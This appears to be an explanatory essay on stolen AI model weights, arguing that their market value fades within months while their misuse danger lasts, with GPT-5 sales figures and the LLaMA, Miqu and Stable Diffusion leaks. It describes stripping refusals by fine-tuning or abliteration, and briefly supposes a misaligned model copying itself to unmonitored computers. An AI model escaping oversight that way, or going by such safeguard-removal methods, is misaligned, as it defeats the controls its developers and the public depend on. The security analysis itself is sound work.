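# Stolen AI model weights: how their market value fades while their dangers last

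## A model file's market value and the danger it carries

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude is stored as a file of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers set these numbers by repeatedly running the model on enormous amounts of text, measuring its errors, and adjusting each number to reduce them, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished file and suitable computers can run the model. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Further training makes a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged.

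Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models secret. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Customers use these closed models through the servers of the developer or a partner. Other developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot with its Kimi models, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Containment means keeping weights from anyone the developer has not authorised, and how long it needs to last is an open question. A frontier model attracts customers until newer models overtake it, and eventually its developer retires it, meaning it stops serving the model, though the weights may stay in storage. The model's abilities, including any help it can give with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, do not go out of date in the same way.

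### Why nobody can recall a copy

Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which is small enough for a portable drive. Getting that much data out of a guarded network unnoticed is harder, so some developers limit how much data can leave theirs.

After the theft, the developer has no connection to the copy. It runs on the thief's machines and would still work if the developer deleted the original. The developer can't change or disable it the way a company can change a lost password or send out an update for faulty software.

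The theft also removes most of the safeguards that make a closed model hard to misuse. Requests to Claude pass through servers that Anthropic oversees, so the company can look for suspicious patterns and act on them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic said in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it had banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic can't monitor requests to a stolen copy or ban the person running it.

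Refusals differ slightly, because a model's tendency to turn down dangerous requests comes from training and travels with the weights. But whoever holds the weights can change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can add skills or remove refusals with far less computing than the original training took. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and erases it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". He was talking about models that companies publish on purpose, but someone with a stolen file can modify it just as freely.

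### The argument that danger outlasts value

The case for guarding old models runs like this:

1. A model's market value depends on how it compares with its rivals, so it falls as better models appear.
2. A model's abilities belong to the file, so they stay.
3. The developer's own loss from a theft therefore shrinks with time, while the public's loss may not.
4. Containment therefore matters for longer than the developer has a commercial reason to provide it.

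The last step is inferred from the other three, which need different kinds of evidence. Prices and usage figures can show whether, and how fast, a leading model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 loses market value.

A stolen model's abilities seem to last almost by definition, since a checkpoint does not change, but people may learn to get more out of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Two of these are refining a model for particular tasks and using more computing power for each answer. The holder of an old file can use both, so a stolen model could become somewhat more dangerous after the theft. Whether anyone bothers with an outdated model is a separate question, and the best evidence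 on it is what later happened to leaked models.

The claim about losses is the weakest because it assumes that a developer would mainly lose sales. A theft could also bring lawsuits, trouble with regulators and the exposure of methods that the developer still uses in newer models. The "may not" is also an important qualification, because the public's loss depends partly on which models rivals release. An old model that helps with an attack does little extra harm if every would-be attacker can download a better one for free.

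The rivals are different, however, because customers compare a model with the best one they can pay for, while an attacker who wants no monitoring compares a stolen model with the best one he can run himself. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it beat some closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The catch-up lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. During this lag, a closed model can lose its customers to a newer closed model. From then until an open-weight model catches up, the file earns little, but stealing it would still give attackers something new. The argument depends on how long this period lasts, and for which abilities.

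### Absolute and marginal hazard

A model's absolute hazard is the harm it could help cause, judged on its own abilities. Its marginal hazard is the harm a stolen copy adds beyond what attackers could already cause with freely available models and other tools. Researchers test for marginal hazard by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with other available tools, such as the internet.

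A simple expression puts these together. For one kind of harm, the danger that a stolen file adds at time *t* is

D(t) = (A − F(t)) × (1 − R(t))

where A is the file's fixed ability to help with that harm, F(t) is the ability that free models and other tools already offer, and R(t) is the share of the harm that improved defences now prevent, from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (complete protection). If F(t) exceeds A, the danger is zero. Leaving F(t) out gives the absolute hazard, as far as defences still allow it.

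Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a stolen model scores 10 for help with cyberattacks, the best free model scores 4, and defences have not improved. The added danger is 6. Two years later, free models score 9 and defenders can prevent half of the harm, so the added danger is (10 − 9) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Suppose the same stolen model also scores 10 for help with some biological task, where free models have reached only 5 and defences have not improved. The added danger there is still 5. There may therefore be no single date on which the model stops being dangerous.

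The expression is crude, and it could mislead in several ways:

- No real scale allows this subtraction. Ability may also work by thresholds: if a model just above some level can carry a novice through a whole project and one just below it cannot, a small gap between A and F(t) matters a great deal.
- F(t) and R(t) are linked, because defenders use free models too. In a July 2026 letter that CBS News quotes, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open models "broaden defensive capability". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in after the guardrails on closed models had blocked the work.
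- A falling D(t) does not mean that the world is getting safer. It can fall simply because attackers now have something just as good for free.

D(t) also measures the danger at one moment, but a thief keeps the file. The benefit of preventing a theft today is the sum of D(t) over all the time that follows, so a small yearly danger that lasts can add up to more than a large one that passes quickly.

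### Who would steal a model, and for how long

Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls hastily written, lists possible motives for theft. A reader pointed out in the comments that several of them are really reasons why a thief would be disappointed. Most of the commercial motives weaken as a model ages.

Banerjee doubts that a thief could compete with a model's developer by selling access to the stolen model at a lower price, even if the model were new. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices, and a developer that lost an unreleased model would probably release its best one and outcompete the thief. If the stolen model were old, customers would already have left it.

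Banerjee mostly doubts that a thief could resell stolen weights to another government, though this option looks more promising at first and he imagines prices of $100 million or more. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a buyer gains little by paying. That objection grows stronger with each month after a model's release.

Weights reveal a model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but in Banerjee's view little else about the developer's research. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could extract trade secrets by questioning it. The commenter doubted that current models were trained on such documents. Whatever a thief learned would lose value as the field advanced, though perhaps more slowly than the model itself, since developers reuse methods from one generation to the next.

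Timing matters most for a thief who wants a model before its release. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research and overtake the leader. The model would lose that value once equally good research tools were on sale, but a lead gained in the meantime could last.

A stolen model can stay dangerous after its market value fades. Banerjee has in mind an attacker who strips out the safeguards and uses the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. This attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task, so a better one on sale elsewhere hardly matters, particularly if it is monitored and refuses harmful requests. The motive for theft would disappear only if a free model did the task as well or a defence made the task pointless.

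Banerjee worries much less about weaker thieves than about states, which he expects to be the more frightening threat in any case. That seems right for a heavily guarded frontier model, but it is less clear for an old one. If a developer relaxes security once a model stops making money, a criminal or terrorist group that could never have stolen it in its first year might be able to in its third.

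He lists two further possibilities that have little to do with money. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, might copy itself to unmonitored computers regardless of its market price. Or activists might publish the weights on principle. Free models of similar quality would give them less reason to, but if they did it anyway, everyone with a use for the file would have it. Sorting thieves by motive has this problem in general, because a thief who steals for money can sell to a buyer who wants a weapon.

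Criminals who only want money currently have an easier method, which security researchers call LLMjacking: stealing a company's login credentials for a commercial model and reselling the access. Investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some victims (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The victim pays for the computing and the thief needs no chips, so a profit-seeking thief has little reason to want an old model's weights. The victim can revoke a stolen credential but not a copied file, so people who do want the weights are more likely to care about escaping oversight.

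### What is publicly known about theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, though Meta's LLaMA leaked to the public in 2023 after the company had shared it with researchers. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights, and for an account of their defences. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The competitive advantage in his first warning fades as newer models appear, but the danger in the second depends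 on what the stolen model can do.

Alper adds that only a few cases of weight theft are known. The companies have many times reported extraction, in which a rival trains its own model on a closed model's answers without obtaining the weights. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". The report's five headline findings include no allegation of stolen weights, though it also has a classified annex. If extraction works as well as the committee believes, a commercial rival has even less need to steal a model file.

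The nearest thing to a weight theft in late 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, after an outside investigation, it said the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports only that the breach affected these items, which leaves open whether anyone took the weights. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group. Since its business is open models, the files were probably customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download, and if so, their theft would add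 almost no danger. The episode is more useful as a lesson about evidence, because the company needed about five weeks to find out that an intruder had reached model files at all.

A skilled state would leave fewer traces than a criminal group, and it would have reason to keep quiet. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm the state's diplomatic relations, and that a developer could recognise its own model if it had trained the model to respond to a secret trigger phrase. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore only weak evidence that states have not stolen weights. It is stronger evidence for terrorists and activists, whose thefts would be more likely to be discovered through use or publication.

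Reports on the developers' security give no reason to think that a state would fail to steal their models. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A Reuters summary, carried by Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3. RAND meant level 3 to stop criminal groups and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 to stop the hackers of leading states. If the rating is right, these companies cannot yet keep out the most capable thieves, even while their models are new and earning money.

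## GPT-5: how fast a leading model loses market value

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it as its main model with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In those four months, the company took in about $6 billion. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated how much of that was profit and whether that profit covered the cost of developing the model. The paper was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress and discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers had no accounts for single models, so they estimated the figures from press reports and company statements.

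### Four months of revenue against the cost of development

The revenue figure covers everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues assumed steady exponential growth between those points, which gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month, or $6.1 billion for the whole period.

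OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and kept 33% of it after paying for inference, the computing needed to run its models for customers. This implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year. GPT-5's four months brought in a little under half of the year's revenue, so Sevilla and colleagues assigned them the same share of the inference cost, about $4.1 billion, and added $0.2 billion for other equipment. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of 30%, with a 90% confidence interval from 25% to 45%. A March 2026 revision of the page raised the inference estimate, so the current profit figure is lower than the original.

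This method divides the computing bill in proportion to revenue, so GPT-5's margin was bound to come out close to OpenAI's margin for the year. The 30% is therefore a better estimate of OpenAI's margin in 2025 than of GPT-5's.

Staff cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and legal work $0.2 billion, which used up the gross profit. The operating margin before research costs was about -5%, with a plausible range of -30% to 10%. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue.

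Development costs are harder to assign to one model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. They counted only the roughly $5 billion spent between 16 April, when OpenAI released its earlier model o3, and GPT-5's release in August. By this estimate, OpenAI spent more than twice as much in the four months before GPT-5's release as it made in gross profit in the four months after.

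The $5 billion could be too low, because it leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 drew on, such as the reasoning model o1, or too high, because it includes research that will also help with GPT-6. Counting GPT-5.2 as well brings the combined gross profit to about $4 billion by early March 2026, but it also raises the development cost to more than $7 billion.

These figures test a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. As Sevilla and colleagues paraphrase it, each model earns enough to repay its own development, and the companies lose money only because they are already paying for a bigger successor. In an invented example, a model costs $1 billion to develop and makes a gross profit of $2 billion the next year, while its developer spends $5 billion on the next model. The company loses $3 billion that year, even though the model's gross profit was twice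 its development cost.

GPT-5 did not manage this in four months, but the result depends on the period counted. If GPT-5 were credited with all of OpenAI's later gross profit, it would have covered the $5 billion in roughly nine months. That is too generous, since GPT-5.2 earned much of the later money and had its own development costs. Still, Amodei's claim could be true of a model's full year of sales but not of its first four months.

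OpenAI's revenue kept growing after GPT-5 lost its lead, and reached about $2.1 billion in February 2026. Its customers could switch to GPT-5.2 without leaving the company. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which describes the model's weights better than OpenAI's business. Someone who stole GPT-5 in February 2026 would have had a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

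### How long a lead lasts

Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short time as a leading model to competition. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, a little over three months after GPT-5, and in their view the new model had arguably surpassed the base model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's history of the index, GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-5 led for 61 days, the fifth-longest lead in the record.

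That count makes leads look shorter than customers would find them, because any rise in the top score ends a lead, however small. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model that scored less than half a point higher. Another company's model didn't pass GPT-5 until day 103. The order can also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Claude Fable 5 is just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the history of leaders but just ahead of it in a later Epoch AI table. Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

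Open-weight models take longer to catch up than closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It averaged six months under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed model.

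The stricter figure is probably more useful here. Over the same period, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of 8 points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap amounts to about seven months. Epoch AI says its estimate may still be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

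Open-weight models took longer than average to overtake GPT-5. The first clearly open-weight model to score above it in Epoch AI's tables seems to be Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5. The looser test would probably give an earlier date, since Kimi K2.5 had scored 148 in January and the margins of error are several points wide. The gap has sometimes been shorter. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lagged by a little over four months, as it scored higher than every closed model released before March.

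Going by these dates, GPT-5 was behind a rival company's model but ahead of every free model for about five months, from November 2025 to April 2026. The index measures general ability, so this period could be much shorter or longer for a narrow skill, such as finding security flaws in software.

Eventually the same ability reaches ordinary computers. In a review of its findings from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a model whose ability stays fixed.

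### The price of the same ability

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time. They covered tests of science, mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

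log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, *t* is time in years, and *c* measures how the cost of a given score changes each year. For models on the price-performance frontier, where no earlier model was both cheaper and better, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, halving about every four or five months. Among all models it fell almost half as fast, and it fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On a difficult science test, the cost of the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and that of the lowest band by 1.7.

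If such a trend held for GPT-5, a customer could have bought the same ability a year later for a tenth to a fifth of the price. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest ones are larger and do more reasoning for each answer. Customers may have spent much of the potential savings on better models.

An index from the Oxford Internet Institute shows a slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's ability from public benchmark scores. He measured the price change between January 2025 and July 2026 in two ways:

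- Following each model's own price from month to month gives a fall of about 7% a year.
- Holding ability constant across models gives a fall of about 40% a year, though anything from 10% to 59% fits the data.

The difference between the two comes from new models. A new model goes on sale at about the same price as the models it outperforms, so customers get a more capable model for their money, while the old model's price hardly changes. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the index.

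At a 40% annual decline, the price of a given ability takes about 16 months to halve, against four or five months in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest way to reach a given score, which suits a buyer who keeps switching models, whereas Zhu averages over all models on sale, including ones that a buyer looking for the lowest price would not choose. Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks he uses. He suspects that six of them had leaked into training data, and leaving them out makes the estimated price decline much smaller under two of his three methods, though it barely changes the ranking of the models.

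Two of Zhu's results count against a rapid, continuous loss of value. His index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough to hide a moderate fall. He also could not establish a fall in the price per completed task, rather than per token, because newer models may use more tokens to do the same job. The per-task test is weak, since his token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

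A list price is therefore a poor guide to what an old model is worth. The price can stay the same while customers leave and the developer sells fewer tokens. Companies seldom publish token sales for a single model. They also keep most of their discounts secret, so actual prices may have fallen faster than list prices.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, offer a theory of why this happens. They treat a trained model as a type of capital, like a machine, whose profit depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. When one company improves its model, every other company's model loses economic value, even though nothing has happened to it. They call this the Red Queen effect, because a company has to keep investing just to hold its position. Their basic equation is

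dK/dt = F(C, D) - δ(t) × K

K is the company's stock of AI capability, F is the new capability it produces from computing power C and data D, and δ(t) is the depreciation rate. The paper explores the consequences with a simulation and does not estimate δ from the sales of any real model, so it explains a fast decline but does not measure its speed.

The equation also subtracts depreciation from K, defined as capability, although a rival's new release lowers only a model's profit. This hardly matters for a company's accounts, but it means the equation can't describe a stolen file, which stays as capable as before.

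### How long old models stay on sale

Anthropic keeps its models on sale for much longer than a few months, which suggests that they don't lose all their value that quickly. The table combines release dates from Epoch AI with retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Model | Released | Retired | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
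| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 14 months |

Claude 3 Opus led Epoch AI's index for only 40 days, so it spent about 95% of its time on sale behind at least one other model. Claude Opus 4 never led, because OpenAI's o3 already had a higher score when Opus 4 came out, but Anthropic still sold it for 13 months. Customers evidently choose models for reasons that a combined test score doesn't measure. They may also be slow to switch, because Anthropic advises them to test their applications thoroughly before moving to a new model, and that takes work.

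However, these periods don't measure demand cleanly. Anthropic sets the earliest possible retirement date for the models it currently recommends at a year after release, so a 12-month life partly reflects policy. The dates also apply only to platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon and Google set their own dates on theirs and may sell a model for longer.

A model could also still have paying customers when it is retired, so retirement doesn't prove that it has become worthless. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, which suggests that the company benefits more from using its chips to run newer models. It acknowledges that some users value specific old models, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

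So a top model does lose its lead within months, but it keeps selling for a year or more, probably at a declining rate. It typically loses first place in about two months, or three to four if only a rival company's clearly better model counts. A free equivalent tends to arrive after four to eight months. None of this evidence shows how quickly a single model's revenue falls before it is retired. A developer whose six-month-old model is stolen could still lose some sales, but after the retirement date it has no sales of that model left to protect.

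### How rivals catch up without stealing anything

A developer can lose part of its lead through the answers it sells. The extraction that AI companies report is a form of distillation, the training of a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Martens (2025), of the economic research institute Bruegel, explains that distillation became more useful once models learned to reason step by step, because teachers can supply the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Smaller models learn more efficiently from examples that include these steps. The student's developer pays for the answers but avoids many of the experiments needed to develop the teacher.

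Distillation shortens a lead because a developer has to let customers question the teacher model to earn money from it. Every release gives rivals new training material, and a developer that refused all suspicious customers would also turn away some honest ones. Developers can slow distillation by hiding the reasoning steps or blocking accounts that send questions in bulk. Zhang and Zhang list distillation beside weight theft as a way a model's value can leak to competitors.

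Distillation may also contribute to falling prices, since a small student model costs less to run than its teacher. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason why costs fell fastest for the highest scores, but they did not test the idea. Nobody has shown how much of the four-month lag is due to distillation and how much to the rivals' own research.

A distilled model learns mainly what its developer asked the original model about, and it may learn that imperfectly. A thief who takes the original's weights gets all of its abilities, including any that nobody has yet looked for. A distilled model may be enough for a rival who wants a good product for programmers. But the stolen weights keep some of their appeal for an attacker who needs a rare skill that the original refuses to demonstrate, because he can't easily get that skill by asking.

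### What the same file is worth to different people

A model is worth more to its owner than the revenue it brings in, and the owner keeps this extra value after a theft. GPT-5 may not have repaid its development cost, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that a model can attract customers and investors, and that the research behind it carries over into its successors. Zhang and Zhang add that a model with more users generates more feedback, which its developer can use to improve the next one.

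A rival who steals the same file gets none of the customers, staff or feedback, so he mainly gains time. If a free model of equal quality appears L months after the stolen model's release, a thief who takes the model at age *a* gains a head start of about L - *a* months. With the stricter average lag of six months, stealing a four-month-old model gains him two months. GPT-5's lag was a little over eight months, so a thief would have gained about eight months by stealing it on the day of its release and about four by stealing it when GPT-5.2 replaced it. By the end of April 2026, stealing it would have given him no head start in general ability.

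These figures don't cover unreleased models, which have no price and no place in the index. Outsiders can't distil an unreleased model because they can't query it, so theft may be the only way to get its abilities early. Stealing a model before release also gives a longer head start, because the catch-up lag begins only at release. If a developer holds a model back for three months and free models match it six months after release, someone who stole it at the start of that period would be nine months ahead of the public. The thief could use that time for research or attacks without selling access.

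However, a model also loses market value while its developer holds it back, because rivals keep releasing new ones. If a developer shelves a model for a year, the model may be worth little as a product by the time it is ready for sale, and it will have earned nothing.

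## LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5: outdated models that stayed in use

LLaMA is a language model from Meta, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from text. Outsiders have had the weights of both for years, so these models give more direct evidence about old models than GPT-5 can. Neither was a stolen frontier model. LLaMA leaked in March 2023 after Meta released it only to researchers, and the New York company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 openly in October 2022. Their histories show what people do with old weights that are easy to get, but they are weaker evidence of what a thief would do with weights he kept to himself.

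### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to download the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the link spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta sent takedown requests, but users were already sharing the model over BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down.

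The leak cost Meta little in sales because the company wasn't selling LLaMA. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eleven days after the leak, and LLaMA was then well behind the best closed model.

Free alternatives took longer. In May the company MosaicML published a model that it said matched the smallest LLaMA. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, which was better than LLaMA at comparable sizes. Anyone could download it and use it commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Someone who took the leaked file in its first week had a head start of about four and a half months over someone who waited for Llama 2. After that, the leaked file had no advantage in general ability over a legal download.

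The head start also favored bad actors. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, argues that they would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright.

### What other people added to the same file

Meta's original LLaMA could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions. On 13 March 2023 a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA fine-tuned to follow them. The team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five students on the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

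Stanford had its copy of LLaMA legitimately, and according to *Runaway LLaMA*, the team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. This did little to contain the model, because the method was public and other developers reproduced the result within days.

At the end of March a group from several American universities announced Vicuna. They had spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In a test graded by GPT-4, Vicuna's answers scored more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's and beat those of LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. The developers called this test "non-scientific". It covered only 80 questions, and a model used as a judge can give high scores to answers that merely sound right.

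Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning several open models, including LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests then showed that the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style but had closed little of the gap in factual accuracy, or on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. This fits with *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which concludes from earlier studies that models acquire most of their core knowledge during the long initial training. Cheap fine-tuning mostly makes that knowledge easier to use. Spending $300 on fine-tuning won't produce an expert in a dangerous task from a model that holds little useful knowledge about it, but it might make a model much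 more helpful if it already holds a lot.

Other improvements made the same weights easier to run or able to handle longer texts. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop by storing each weight less precisely. In June, researchers at Meta increased the amount of text LLaMA could take in at once from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768, with fewer than 1,000 steps of extra training.

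*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates such gains for a range of published techniques, including tools such as web browsers, better prompts, programs that break a task into steps, and methods that pick the best of several answers. It compares them by how much computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most of the techniques, this was more than 5 times as much as the developer had used, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.

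These figures come from other people's benchmark results, not new experiments. A technique that helps with mathematics may do nothing for another task, and two fivefold gains don't necessarily combine into a 25-fold gain. Even so, a fivefold gain roughly matches a year's growth in the computing that frontier developers use for training, which Epoch AI has estimated at four to five times a year.

The expression for added danger treated the file's ability A as fixed, but LLaMA's history suggests writing A(t) instead. In the earlier invented example, a stolen model scored 10 and free models reached 9 after two years, a gap of 1. If new tools had raised the stolen model to 12 in the meantime, the gap would be 3. But people use most such tools on free models too, and equal improvements to both leave the gap unchanged. The gap widens only if the thief does something that users of free models can't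 copy, or if a tool works better on a stronger model. The second seems quite likely for long tasks, where a weaker model makes more mistakes.

In November 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and question answering that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built on a 13-billion-weight Llama model. Meta released models of that size in both the first and second generations, so it's unclear from the size whether the researchers used the model that leaked or Llama 2, which anyone could download. ChatBIT is therefore evidence that a military research group found an old model worth adapting, but not that the leak helped China's army. Meta responded that a single, outdated version of an American model was irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. That may be true of the competition between countries, but it doesn't show whether ChatBIT works.

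### How soon the owner had a better model

Two other leaks show how far an owner may have moved on from a model by the time it leaks. NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, launched an image generator in early October 2022. Within days, intruders broke into its code repositories and its models appeared online. NovelAI released its second-generation image model about a year later, so the leak exposed a product it was still selling and would keep selling for months.

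The other leak hurt its owner much less. In late January 2024 someone uploaded a language model to Hugging Face under the name "Miqu". Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 and finished training on the day the company released its first public model, in September 2023. Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, on 26 February.

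| Model | Left its owner's control | Owner's better model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | October 2023 | about 12 months |
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 4.5 months |
| Miqu | late January 2024 | Mistral Large, 26 February 2024 | about 4 weeks |

A leak can also damage a company in ways these gaps don't measure. NovelAI lost source code as well as weights, and Mistral had to explain to customers how a model it had shared with one of them became public. Still, two of the three owners had a clearly better model within five months.

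The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu probably had authorised access to the files, or got them from someone who did. Of the three companies, only NovelAI suffered a break-in. Keeping a model from leaking therefore depends on everyone who holds a copy, and sharing a new model with partners creates copies that outlast the partnership.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after better models arrived

The origins of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are disputed. Robin Rombach, of a university group in Munich, and Patrick Esser, of Runway, developed the Stable Diffusion models, and Stability AI paid for much of the computing. When Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022, Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked for the model's removal, according to julien-c in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread that a Hugging Face employee opened. Runway's chief executive replied that there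 had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the computing. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

By then a recall would probably have failed anyway. A participant in the thread quoted the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" from the licence the model inherited from earlier versions, and users had been downloading the file throughout the argument.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's quality was modest even for its time. In notes reproduced in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers admitted that it did not achieve perfect photorealism, could not write legible text and might get faces wrong. Stability AI released a much larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL, in July 2023 and version 3.5 in October 2024. IMG.LY's *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Benchmark Results* now includes the model only as a "legacy contrast", to show how far image generation has come since 2022.

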